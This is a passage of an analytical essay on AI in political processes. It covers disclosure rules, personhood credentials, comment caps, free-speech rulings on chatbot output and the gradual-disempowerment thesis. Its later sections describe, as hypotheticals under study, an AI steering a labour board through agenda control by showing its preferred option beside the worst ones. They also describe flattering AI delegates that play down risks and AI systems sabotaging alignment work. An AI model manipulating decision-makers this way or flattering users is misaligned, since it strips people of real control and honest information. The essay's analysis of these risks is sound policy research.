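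A register also works only where someone checks it. Regulations.gov could refuse unregistered agents, but an agent running on a home computer could pose as a person, so the site would need some proof that anyone not registered as an agent is human.

The demand for readable decisions has a partial precedent in Europe. An Austrian mobile operator refused a customer a €10-a-month contract because of an automated credit assessment. In February 2025, the EU's Court of Justice held that she was entitled to an account of "the procedure and principles actually applied" to her data, and that handing over the algorithm or listing every computational step would not be enough. But *The Hollow Explanation* (SmarterArticles, 2026) cites German research which found that the most popular methods of explaining AI decisions can't show whether a decision was wrong. In a dispute over political activity, the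 system's instructions and a log of its actions would probably be more useful to a court than such an explanation. They would show whether anyone at Dunmore had asked for the email, which is easier to establish than why the model produced that wording.

A control rule could also put responsibility on the wrong person. The Joint Committee on Human Rights' *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026), which Crick quotes, objects that large developers can pass liability to weaker businesses that use their systems, and says responsibility should sit with whoever is best able to prevent harm. Although the shop owner can check her payroll figures, she has no way to tell whether the model slants every comment on labour law.

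*A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood* (Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues, 2025) instead treats personhood as a bundle of rights and responsibilities that a society can split up to solve particular problems. A legislature might then make an ownerless agent liable for its debts without letting it donate to candidates. That could help someone the agent had harmed, but it would do little about lobbying, where there is usually no debt to collect and refusing the agent's messages seems easier.

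### Disclosing AI authorship

*Humans Have Rights. Machines Do Not* (Stanger and Schneier, 2026) proposes a legal requirement to disclose machine-generated political communication, so that citizens know when no person chose the words addressed to them. It also proposes making companies liable for what their AI systems produce, unless a human adopts the output as their own.

The same test would work well for deciding what needs a label. The shop owner's comment would not need one, because she adopted it by signing it, even though she read only the first page, but the AIC's email would, because nobody adopted it. If the rule covered any AI assistance, nearly everything would soon be labeled, and a senator's aide would learn nothing from seeing a label on a letter.

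Disclosure is easiest in channels that already use a form. Regulations.gov could add a checkbox, and lobbying reports could include a question on whether an AI system chose which offices to contact. Emails and phone calls would need a general law. California has had one since 2019. It forbids using a bot to mislead people about its artificial identity in order to sell them something or influence their vote in an election, but it doesn't cover a bot that writes to a legislator about a bill.

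Enforcement can't rely on detectors, which make too many mistakes. A direct question on a form would work better, because knowingly giving a federal agency a false answer is a crime. Prosecutors would still need evidence, such as an employee's testimony or the company's software logs. The rule would work fairly well on trade associations that have lawyers and a reputation to protect, but badly on anonymous senders abroad.

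The Supreme Court has accepted disclosure rules more readily than bans. It upheld registration for paid lobbyists in 1954, and eight of the nine justices upheld the disclosure rules for election advertisements in *Citizens United*. But those rules reveal the people and money behind a message, which a label saying that AI was used does not do. Courts also consider how much a disclosure requirement burdens speakers. In *Kohls v. Bonta* (2024), a federal judge blocked most of a California law on deceptive AI-made election content, partly because the required label would have filled the screen of a parody video.

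The Future of Life Institute expects that AI systems with free-speech rights would sue to overturn labelling rules, and might sometimes win. But humans can already challenge such rules, as a satirist did in the California case.

### Proving that a user is a distinct human

A reCAPTCHA test is meant to check that a human is present. It doesn't check whether the same person has passed it before, so one person could pass it a hundred times and file a hundred comments.

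A personhood credential is meant to fix this. An issuer, perhaps a government office, checks that an applicant is a real person who doesn't already have a credential, and gives her one. Cryptography lets her prove to a website that she holds a valid credential without revealing her name. The website can recognise the same credential if she comes back, but it can't link her to her accounts elsewhere.

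This would be most useful where numbers or speaking time matter, as with remote speakers at a council meeting. It would do little for comments on federal rules, because an agency has to answer a good argument however many people make it. It also wouldn't show who wrote the words. People could rent out their credentials, so an organiser with enough money could still produce five hundred callers, though finding five hundred willing people would be a real obstacle.

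The Brennan Center also wants Congress, state agencies and records offices to check that users are human, but it acknowledges the drawbacks. Even the newer reCAPTCHA, which often requires only ticking a box, collects data on users' behaviour, and at least one study found that it still hinders people with visual impairments. The centre would forbid sharing the data, require its regular deletion, and offer people with disabilities or without fast internet other ways to verify that they are human.

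To get a credential that proves uniqueness, a person would have to do more than tick a box. Alexander and Simon describe legal identity, which usually begins with a birth certificate, as necessary for people to access their rights. If the credential depends on legal identity documents, it will exclude people whose births were never registered and people who left their documents behind when they fled a violent home. Federal agencies now accept comments from such people without asking for documents. An iris scan would avoid the paperwork, but many of the same people have good reason to fear a database of scans.

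Identity checks would also make it harder to speak anonymously. In 1988, Margaret McIntyre handed out leaflets against a school tax in Ohio, some of them signed only "Concerned Parents and Tax Payers". The state fined her $100 for leaving out her name. In *McIntyre v. Ohio Elections Commission* (1995), the Supreme Court struck down the law as applied to her, calling anonymity "a shield from the tyranny of the majority". But in *Doe v. Reed* (2010), the Court held that states may generally publish the names of people who sign a referendum petition. A credential that hides the holder's name would be easier to defend than a demand for identification. Still, a nurse who wants to report her hospital may not trust the credential to hide her name, so complaint lines should continue to accept reports without one.

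### Fees and caps

A flat fee is the simplest way to limit the number of comments on a proposed rule, and probably the worst. At $5 per comment, an industry that expects a rule to cost it $50 million could easily afford $50,000 to send ten thousand comments, while a warehouse worker might decide not to pay $5 to send one.

Giving each sender a free allowance and charging a rising price beyond it would be fairer. But if each legal person got its own allowance, Dunmore's thirty subsidiaries would get thirty. The agency would have to count companies under common control as one sender, much as Zucca proposed for liability. It would also need some proof that individual senders were distinct people.

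Agencies could also cap the length of comments. Federal appeals courts normally limit a main brief to 13,000 words, and a similar cap would discourage AI-written comments that go through every section of a proposal. Data should be exempt, or the cap would keep out evidence like the shop owner's payroll records.

Large volumes of messages burden legislators too. The Brennan Center cites an estimate that many congressional offices spend about half their staff resources on constituents' messages. It also notes that state records laws typically neither limit bots nor let officials decline automated mass requests. The Center proposes letting agencies disregard fraudulent bot submissions. That would cover messages sent in stolen names but not SmartProcure's records requests, which the company sends openly, whereas a cap on volume would cover both.

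The government may charge for using a channel, within limits. Filing a civil case in federal court costs $405, and judges can waive the fee for people who can't afford it. In 1941, the Supreme Court allowed a town to charge for parade permits to cover the cost of policing, but it later struck down a fee that officials could vary based on a march's message. A modest fee with a waiver would probably survive a challenge if officials didn't base the amount on what the sender wanted.

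### Whether the Constitution protects AI output

The First Amendment protects the right to petition the government, which covers letters to legislators, comments to agencies and lawsuits. But the Supreme Court held in *Knight*, a case brought by college instructors, that it doesn't oblige officials to listen. The government therefore has more freedom to ignore AI-written text than to punish people for sending it. Congress could probably let agencies disregard comments that no human had adopted. Fining a shop owner for using AI to draft her comment would restrict her own right to petition, whatever the legal status of the software.

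It is less clear whether the Constitution protects the AI system's output itself. The best-known ruling is *Garcia v. Character Technologies* (2025), in which Megan Garcia sued a chatbot developer after her 14-year-old son killed himself in Florida. He had spent months talking with a chatbot based on a *Game of Thrones* character. The company argued that the First Amendment protected the chatbot's words. It compared the chatbot to software-controlled video game characters, according to Akin Gump's *District Court Denies First Amendment Free Speech Rights for AI Chatbot* (2025).

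Judge Anne Conway let most of the claims proceed. She wrote that she was "not prepared" to hold that the chatbot's output was speech "at this stage". But she also held that the company could assert its users' right to receive it, the Free Speech Center reports. The ruling left open whether the output is speech, and it doesn't bind other judges. FIRE, a free-speech group, calls the judge's analysis cursory on its case page, *Garcia v. Character Technologies, Inc*. The parties agreed to settle in January 2026, before an appeals court could review the ruling.

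Garcia's lawyers had argued from personhood, citing a 1983 case about Blackie, a talking cat whose owners objected to needing a business licence to charge people to hear him. The judges held that a cat isn't a person and has no right to free speech. On this argument, a chatbot isn't a person either, so its words have no speaker whom the Constitution protects. The company called the precedent "misplaced", according to the National Constitution Center's *Lawsuit analyzes First Amendment protection for AI chatbots in civil case*.

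Other people have rights in the same words, which weakens the argument. Corbin Barthold of NetChoice, a technology trade group, described three kinds at a panel of the Congressional Internet Caucus Academy (2026). Readers have a right to receive information, even from an author who has no rights, such as Aristotle. People have a right to use tools of expression, which is why a state can't put a special tax on a newspaper's ink and paper. Developers also make expressive choices, such as how firmly a model should disagree with its user. Kate Ruane of the Center for Democracy & Technology accepted that "Robots don't have First Amendment rights" but thought users had strong ones.

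The Supreme Court protected readers in this way in *Lamont v. Postmaster General* (1965). The Post Office was holding back communist propaganda from abroad unless the addressee asked for it in writing. The Court struck the rule down because it burdened Americans who were entitled to read the material, without deciding whether foreign governments had any right to send it. Tennessee's new definition of "person" fits this pattern because it denies AI systems a legal status without changing the rights of their readers, users and developers. A state statute couldn't reduce those rights anyway, because they come from the federal Constitution.

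Developers' speech rights are the most doubtful. Stanger and Schneier argue that the First Amendment protects expressive choice, and that nobody at the company wrote, read or chose a chatbot's reply. They accuse companies of calling the output speech when a state regulates it and disowning it when it harms somebody. In 2024, for example, Air Canada told a Canadian tribunal that its chatbot was a separate legal entity, responsible for its own actions. They also cite Justice Barrett, who asked in her *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024) opinion whether any human makes an expressive choice when a platform's owners hand moderation to an AI tool. Megan Iorio of the Electronic Privacy Information Center said on the panel that some of what developers do is expressive and much of it isn't. That seems right, since deciding that a model should refuse to praise dictators is an editorial choice, but a false statistic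 that surprises everyone at the company is hard to describe as one.

Later cases haven't settled the matter. In 2026, xAI told a federal court in Colorado that every choice in building its Grok model was an expressive act. The widow of a man killed in a shooting at Florida State University is asking another federal court to reject OpenAI's free-speech defence, according to Law360's *Widow Says Free Speech Can't Shield OpenAI In Shooting Suit*. In August, in a case that didn't concern chatbots, a federal judge in San Jose ruled that the First Amendment protects social media companies' blocking of speech but not their recommendations. Techdirt's *Federal Court Rules That Blocking Speech Is Protected By The First Amendment* (2026) strongly criticises the decision.

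Whether a rule on AI-written political messages survives a challenge may depend mainly on how it affects readers. A ban on AI-written leaflets would keep arguments from voters, who could object on their own behalf. They would have much less reason to object to a short label on those grounds, because it gives them more information.

### Who would lose from a ban on AI help

Suppose a warehouse worker who speaks mostly Spanish wants to comment on the federal rule on work schedules. After a night shift, she tells an AI system how often her hours change and what she pays for childcare at short notice. The system finds the relevant section, compares her costs with the agency's estimate and writes two pages in English. Without that help she might send one angry sentence or nothing, while the retailers' association has lawyers who can write forty pages with or without AI.

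A rule against AI-assisted comments would therefore keep the worker from commenting, while the association could still comment if its staff worked some overtime. The Brennan Center notes that agencies' preference for technical comments, which often come from industry, tends to skew results towards the powerful. It also cites suggestions that AI could alert people to relevant proposals, summarise the technical literature and help write comments, which could bring in people who lack the time or confidence. Lazar and Cuéllar (2025), in *AI Agents and Democratic Resilience*, hope that agents could guide people through complicated systems and help them organise against companies or governments that overreach.

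This objection to a general ban seems decisive. Labels could cause some of the same harm. An official who distrusts AI might skip the worker's labelled comment, while the association's lawyers rewrite the software's draft enough to call it their own.

The benefits of AI help are less certain than the harm of banning it. Self-represented plaintiffs who seem to use AI haven't won more often, and most of the models that Spangher and colleagues tested were more aligned with industry than with unions. Large organisations will also use these tools, and they have more money to spend on them. That is a reason to limit how much one organisation can send rather than to ban AI help, since a limit wouldn't affect someone who sends a single comment.

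Lazar and Cuéllar also warn that agents could flood public debate until real people leave it. They argue that setting the agenda, forming views and making the final choice lose what makes them worthwhile when people outsource them. The worker chose the subject and knew what she wanted before she opened the program. If the program had generated both the choice of rule and her objection to it, and she had supplied only her name, she would have gained very little from taking part.

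## What the open routes mean for gradual disempowerment

A worker who signs an objection that software chose and wrote gives up very little control. But if most people dealt with government this way, and officials used similar software to read what arrived, humans could end up deciding far less than the signatures suggest. Gradual disempowerment is this loss of control across a whole society, and Kulveit and colleagues argue that it could become permanent.

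### The argument in steps

People steer institutions on purpose when they vote, strike or choose what to buy. Kulveit and colleagues think a less visible mechanism may matter more. Economies, states and cultures have never been able to run without human work, so they have had to keep people alive and fairly cooperative. In the United States about 60% of GDP goes to pay for labour, and most of what the economy produces goes to consumers, who can buy it mainly because they earn wages. The argument then runs:

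1. AI systems become cheaper or better than people at more and more of this work.
2. Companies and governments replace people with AI, because those that hold back lose to those that don't.
3. Institutions then have less reason to look after people, who have less to bargain with.
4. Influence lost in one area becomes harder to keep in the others, since money affects policy and both affect culture.
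5. Eventually people no longer have the means to win their influence back.

States need people in several ways. A government that needs skilled workers builds schools, and one that lives on income tax has to keep taxpayers earning and willing to pay. Even a dictator needs police officers, who might refuse to fire on a crowd. Kulveit and colleagues cite rentier states as evidence. These states live largely on oil or similar income and tend to answer less to their citizens. Norway is an exception because it has stayed democratic with a great deal of oil money, though it was a democracy before it found any.

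In *The Risk of Gradual Disempowerment from AI*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz agrees with the overall argument but doubts that taxes are so important. He puts more weight on people's ability to rebel or stop working, which a government with AI workers and AI police would have less reason to fear.

Political channels come in at the fourth step. Suppose the hardware chain Dunmore replaces most of its shop staff with AI systems and robots. It now has higher profits and fewer employees who might object to anything. When the legislature considers a tax on automation, Dunmore lobbies against it, and the workers' union, which has lost most of its members, can't afford to reply. The tax fails, so Dunmore's competitors automate too. Nobody in this story wants to disempower anyone, and the AI systems do exactly what their owner asks. (The paper's own example of money affecting both policy and culture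 is the tobacco industry, which managed it for decades without any AI.)

People would also use the same channels to push back. Kulveit and colleagues warn that the obvious remedy, taxing AI profits to pay everyone an income, would only shift the burden. People would then depend on the state for their living, and the state would depend on AI companies for its revenue. The former shop workers would need their letters to legislators to have more influence than they do now, but they would have less to offer in return.

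*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) distinguishes having little influence from permanently losing every realistic way to regain it. A county whose software drafts the budget may have little say over this year's draft, but it can take the job back if its accountants can still write a budget themselves. The fifth step is therefore what would make this a catastrophe, and it is also the hardest to find evidence for.

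### Counting coalitions

Moon and Boudreaux, of the research organisation RAND, try to make the loss measurable in *A Formal Model of How Artificial Intelligence Erodes Human Agency* (2026). They use social choice theory, the mathematics of how groups reach decisions. In that theory, a coalition is decisive if the group chooses whatever the coalition's members agree on, regardless of what everyone else wants. If a decisive coalition has only one member, *Impossibility in Belief Merging* (2016), which applies the idea to combining people's beliefs, calls that member a dictator. A decisive coalition is minimal if it would stop being decisive after losing any member.

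Moon and Boudreaux propose tracking how decisive coalitions are distributed, how large the minimal ones are and who belongs to them. They describe three pathways by which AI could reduce human agency:

- **Human disenfranchisement:** fewer humans take part in the decision.
- **AI enfranchisement:** AI systems become members of the groups that decide.
- **AI agenda control:** AI systems shape which options reach the humans who decide.

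On a hypothetical five-seat labour board that decides by majority, any three or more members can win, which makes 16 winning coalitions.

| Board | Winning coalitions | All-human ones | Smallest size that wins |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five humans | 16 | 16 | 3 |
| Four humans, one AI | 16 | 5 | 3 |
| Three humans, two AIs | 16 | 1 | 3 |
| Two humans, three AIs | 16 | 0 | 3 |
| Three humans, two seats abolished | 4 | 4 | 2 |
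| Five humans, choosing from an AI's shortlist | 16 | 16 | 3 |

The second, third and fourth rows show AI enfranchisement. One AI member can't win alone, but it belongs to 11 of the 16 winning coalitions. With two AI members, the humans can win without AI support only if all three agree. With three AI members, the humans can't win without AI support. The fifth row shows disenfranchisement, where humans still make every decision, but two people are enough to make one.

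In the last row, the board has 12 possible ways to regulate work schedules, and an AI system chooses which three the members see. The number of human coalitions stays the same, even though the members never see the other nine options. Suppose all five members would rank the 12 options in the same order. An AI system that wanted the tenth-best option could show it alongside the two worst, and the members would choose it unanimously. The system could get any of the top ten adopted this way.

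The board's one protection is being able to leave the law as it is. If it can always do that, and only four of the 12 options are better than the current law, the AI system can steer it only towards one of those four or towards no change. That still gives the system a good deal of power, and a board facing a deadline may have to change the law.

Counting coalitions alone doesn't detect the missing options. Counting the choices each coalition can settle would also help, because 12 options make 66 pairs, while three options make only three pairs. But somebody first has to know that there were originally 12 options. In RAND's *Will We Know If AI Takes Over?* (2026), Boudreaux calls agenda control the subtlest of the three mechanisms because people wouldn't know about the options an AI system had left out.

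In the model's end state, a single minimal coalition is decisive for every choice. That coalition could be one AI system, one human, or all the members of a jury that must be unanimous. The end state is therefore hard to interpret without knowing who is in the coalition.

### Where each channel fits

An outsider who writes to an agency or sues it doesn't get a vote on the decision, so most channels feed agenda control.

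| Channel | Main pathway | How |
|---|---|---|
| Comments on rules | Agenda control | AI-written comments affect which objections the agency has to answer |
| Lawsuits | Agenda control | An AI agent picks which rules a judge reviews |
| Lobbying and letters | Agenda control | An AI system drafts the amendment that an aide passes on |
| Records requests | Agenda control, indirectly | The records show whom to approach and when |
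| Complaints and tips | Agenda control | Reports affect which businesses inspectors visit |
| Public meetings | Disenfranchisement | Synthetic callers use up the time that residents would have had |
| Election money | None of the three | Money affects which humans hold the seats |
| AI-run companies | Enfranchisement, where companies vote | A company casts the vote its AI manager chose |
| Human proxies | None of the three, if they are sincere | A person votes for what an AI system persuaded them to want |
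| AI inside government | Agenda control, then disenfranchisement | Software writes the shortlist, and later officials stop checking it |

AI enfranchisement is rare, and the closest thing to it doesn't require an AI to be a legal person. If Delaware made its proposed Artificial Intelligence Companies permanent, one that bought a house in Fenwick Island could probably register to vote in town elections, and its AI manager could decide how it votes.

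The rows for election money and human proxies show a gap in the model. If a chatbot persuades three members of the labour board, its preferred option wins with an all-human coalition and a full list of options. Persuasion changes what the members want, which none of the three pathways describes well. Advertisers and friends also persuade people, so a measure that counted every persuaded member as a loss of human agency would count ordinary human persuasion as a loss too.

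*Individual Disempowerment through an Advice Channel* (2026) suggests a way to draw the line. It compares what a person could have achieved alone with what they can expect to achieve once they have an AI adviser, and judges both by the goals they started with:

disempowerment = value attainable alone − expected value with the adviser

If an agency head could have written a rule worth 60 points by her own original standards, and the system leads her to one worth 45, her loss is 15. If it leads her to one worth 80, her loss is minus 20, a gain. The model also measures how much she could still secure by ignoring the advice. Under the paper's assumptions, that amount falls as she becomes more compliant, even if her goals never change. The paper acknowledges that its baseline, 60 points in this example, stays fixed even though people's unaided skills fade with disuse.

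*Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) used automated analysis on 1.5 million conversations with Claude to look for signs that a conversation could distort what users believed or valued, or lead them to act against their own values. The most common severe problem, a distorted picture of reality, was a risk in fewer than one conversation in 1,000. One of the paper's hypothetical examples is a person who values a forest and is able to write her own public comment, but is short of time and has an AI system draft it. The comment that the agency receives misstates her position.

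The real problems were concentrated in personal matters such as relationships and health, so the study provides little direct evidence about politics. Moderate and severe cases seemed to become more common between late 2024 and late 2025 in conversations that users had rated, but this may only reflect a change in who was giving ratings.

### What an exclusion does to the process

Laws against AI personhood directly affect the rows of the board table with AI members, but they don't affect the shortlist. If a statute requires board members to be "persons", Tennessee's new definition of that word keeps AI systems off the board. Few boards would have admitted one anyway, so the main effect is that any later decision to admit one would have to be public.

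The exclusions may do more good in the economy than in politics. Kulveit and colleagues list limits on AI ownership of assets among the possible remedies, and an AI system that isn't a legal person can't hold property in its own name. This lack of property rights makes it harder for AI systems to become rich independently and then spend the money on politics, which probably slows one version of gradual disempowerment somewhat, although two AI-run companies that owned each other could get around the rule.

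Kulveit and colleagues think that limits on AI influence will mostly serve as stopgaps, because the more valuable the forbidden activity, the more people gain by getting around the limit. They also point out that a country which gives up the economic benefits of AI may lose influence to countries that don't. A personhood exclusion avoids this problem because it gives up almost none of those benefits, but only because companies can go on using AI for nearly everything they used it for before.

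An exclusion could plausibly do harm by making legislators think they have dealt with the problem, since a ban on AI personhood sounds as if it keeps AI out of government. If it does, I would expect states that passed an exclusion to have then done less about AI-written rules or undisclosed AI lobbying than similar states without one.

 Four states are too few to establish that, and the charge of false assurance remains a guess.

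RAND's main remedy has a similar weakness. Moon and Boudreaux suggest minimum levels of human participation in high-stakes decisions, such as those about weapons or critical infrastructure. The labour board with the AI's shortlist would meet any such minimum, because all five members are human. A useful rule would also have to cover who draws up the options. Boudreaux's habit of setting out his own ideas before asking a model anything would work for a board too.

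### Whether people can still correct course

Petr Jedlička, of the Czech Academy of Sciences, objects in *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) that the thesis leaves out conflict. According to Jedlička, the feedback in these scenarios only makes matters worse, and society slides towards disaster without serious opposition. People also react to what they expect. Just as a rumour that a bank will fail can make it fail, a widespread fear of losing control to AI could start a political movement long before anyone has lost control. The fear is no longer confined to specialists, as CBS News' *The AI doom scenario you've never heard of* shows.

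The 2026 midterms give this objection some support, since voters' anger about AI helped turn the industry's money into a liability. But the objection doesn't show that resistance will succeed, and Jedlička doesn't claim it will. Conflict makes the future harder to predict, and some possible outcomes are bad.

Pensioners are another difficulty for the thesis. Most no longer work, yet politicians in many democracies are afraid to cut their benefits, because pensioners vote. This suggests votes can protect people whose labour nobody needs. A defender would reply that pensioners live among workers who expect to retire one day, and that no country has yet tried democracy with hardly any workers. Both points seem right, so the example weakens the third step without refuting it.

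Tom Davidson, who studies AI and the concentration of power, doubts that owners would lose control. In *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, a set of rough notes, he accepts that wages may disappear but points out that people will still own the companies and governments can tax AI systems' earnings. A few dozen people lead the most important states and AI companies. If their AI systems were truthful, these leaders would learn that they were about to lose power, and there are few enough of them to agree on a response. Davidson therefore expects power to concentrate in a small group of humans. He guesses that this or a catastrophe from misaligned AI is about ten times more likely than every human losing power to well-aligned systems.

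There are several replies:

- Owners may give up control because it pays. Mowshowitz expects people to let AI systems act without supervision because supervised ones will be slower, and those who insist on checking will lose business.
- Income from property depends on the state. Someone who loses their savings today can go back to work, but in an economy without jobs they would have nothing to fall back on.
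- Formal power can become empty. British officials still collect taxes in the king's name, and he has no say in how the government spends them.

The first reply is the strongest, because it describes something companies already do. The example of the king supports the thesis less than it seems to, because English kings lost much of their power through highly visible events: a civil war, an execution and a revolution.

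Davidson's point about concentration seems right, and it matters for personhood laws. A law that lets only humans and their companies be legal persons would still allow a hundred people to own all the AI systems while everyone else lost their influence, and most people would find little comfort in the owners being human.

Davidson also thinks society can deal with these problems as they emerge, with better evidence and better AI to help. Sahoo (2026) argues the opposite in *Policy Myopia as a Mechanism of Gradual Disempowerment in Post-AGI Governance*. In Sahoo's account, governments spend their staff and money on whatever crisis is most visible, hand more of the remaining work to AI, and lose the experts who could have taken it back. Elections continue, but representatives only ratify what the AI recommends. In Sahoo's simulation, human capacity falls past the point of recovery after 15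 to 20 years. Safeguards such as a right to contest AI decisions delay this to between 25 and 35 years but don't prevent it.

Those numbers deserve little weight because the simulation assumes that institutions respond to each loss of capacity by delegating more. A model in which some voters noticed and objected could easily end differently. The mechanism is believable on a small scale, such as in an office that has dismissed its only expert.

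### Whether aligned AI would give people a stronger voice

AI could also make ordinary people more influential. Davidson suggests that many of the problems of oversight would go away if everyone had an AI system that represented their political interests. Kulveit and colleagues themselves propose something similar, which they call AI delegates. The hardware shop owner's AI system already does part of this job, and a delegate could also warn her that the shortlist left out an exemption for small shops. A delegate would be the best available defence against agenda control, because it could search for the nine missing options.

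Davidson goes further and argues that handing decisions to aligned AI may be good in itself, since humans are often selfish and incompetent. Withholding control from a system that would use it better could be a grave mistake.

The effect on the public depends heavily on whom the system is aligned to. The labour board's software might faithfully serve the board, its chair, the governor or the company that sells it, all of whom would want different shortlists. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) warns that a perfectly obedient AI bureaucracy would let leaders "wear the state like an exoskeleton", because no official would be left to refuse an order. Most people would then lose power even though the AI had been successfully aligned.

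It is also unclear whether people would choose delegates that tell them the truth. Sharma and colleagues found that users gave a thumbs-up more often than usual to conversations with moderate or severe potential for disempowerment. Companies that train their models on such ratings could end up selling delegates that flatter users. In trying to make the best case for the gradual disempowerment thesis, Davidson imagines a similar situation in which AI companies compete fiercely and most customers prefer systems that play down the long-term risks. People would then lose influence without any AI system seeking power, because the systems they trusted would not have warned them.

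Davidson doubts that such mild misalignment would last, because millions of AI systems would be working on alignment at great speed. They would either fix the problem or turn out to be sabotaging the work, which is a different and more familiar danger. This argument is reasonable for technical faults but weaker for flattery, which a company could fix but might keep because customers like it.

### Evidence that would tell the views apart

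Boudreaux suggests watching how often humans override AI recommendations, how much time they have to decide, and how many kinds of decision a system handles. He and his colleagues are developing "agency audits" to assess new models this way. But override rates would also fall if the software improved.

Planted errors would help here too. If rejections drop from 10% to 2% but officials still catch nearly all the planted errors, the software has probably improved.

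A similar test would work for agenda control. An agency could occasionally ask a second team to list the options for a rule without using the system, and compare the two lists. If the system regularly leaves out options that the agency head would have preferred, she has lost some control, even though she approves every rule herself.

Moon and Boudreaux also recommend measuring whether an organisation could restore human decision-making. The simplest way is to have people do some of the work without AI. An agency might write one minor rule a year this way and record the time, cost and number of errors. If the rule took three months to write at first and a year by the fifth attempt, the agency would be losing the ability to take the work back. Steady results would support Davidson's view that people can respond when they need to.

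Distinguishing disempowerment from concentrated power requires different evidence. Kulveit and colleagues propose tracking AI's share of GDP separately from the shares of labour and capital, along with the fraction of major corporate decisions that AI systems make. It would also help to track what happens when owners disagree with the system. If Dunmore's directors can still reverse the system's pricing or lobbying decisions and stay in business, the owners have kept their power, whatever has happened to the staff. But owners are losing power too if companies that overrule their AI systems keep going bankrupt.

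For voters, an early test is whether the Congress elected in November 2026 passes rules that the AI industry opposes. Passing them would support Jedlička's view that people push back. Failure would be harder to interpret, because Congress fails to pass most bills and did so long before AI could have been a cause.
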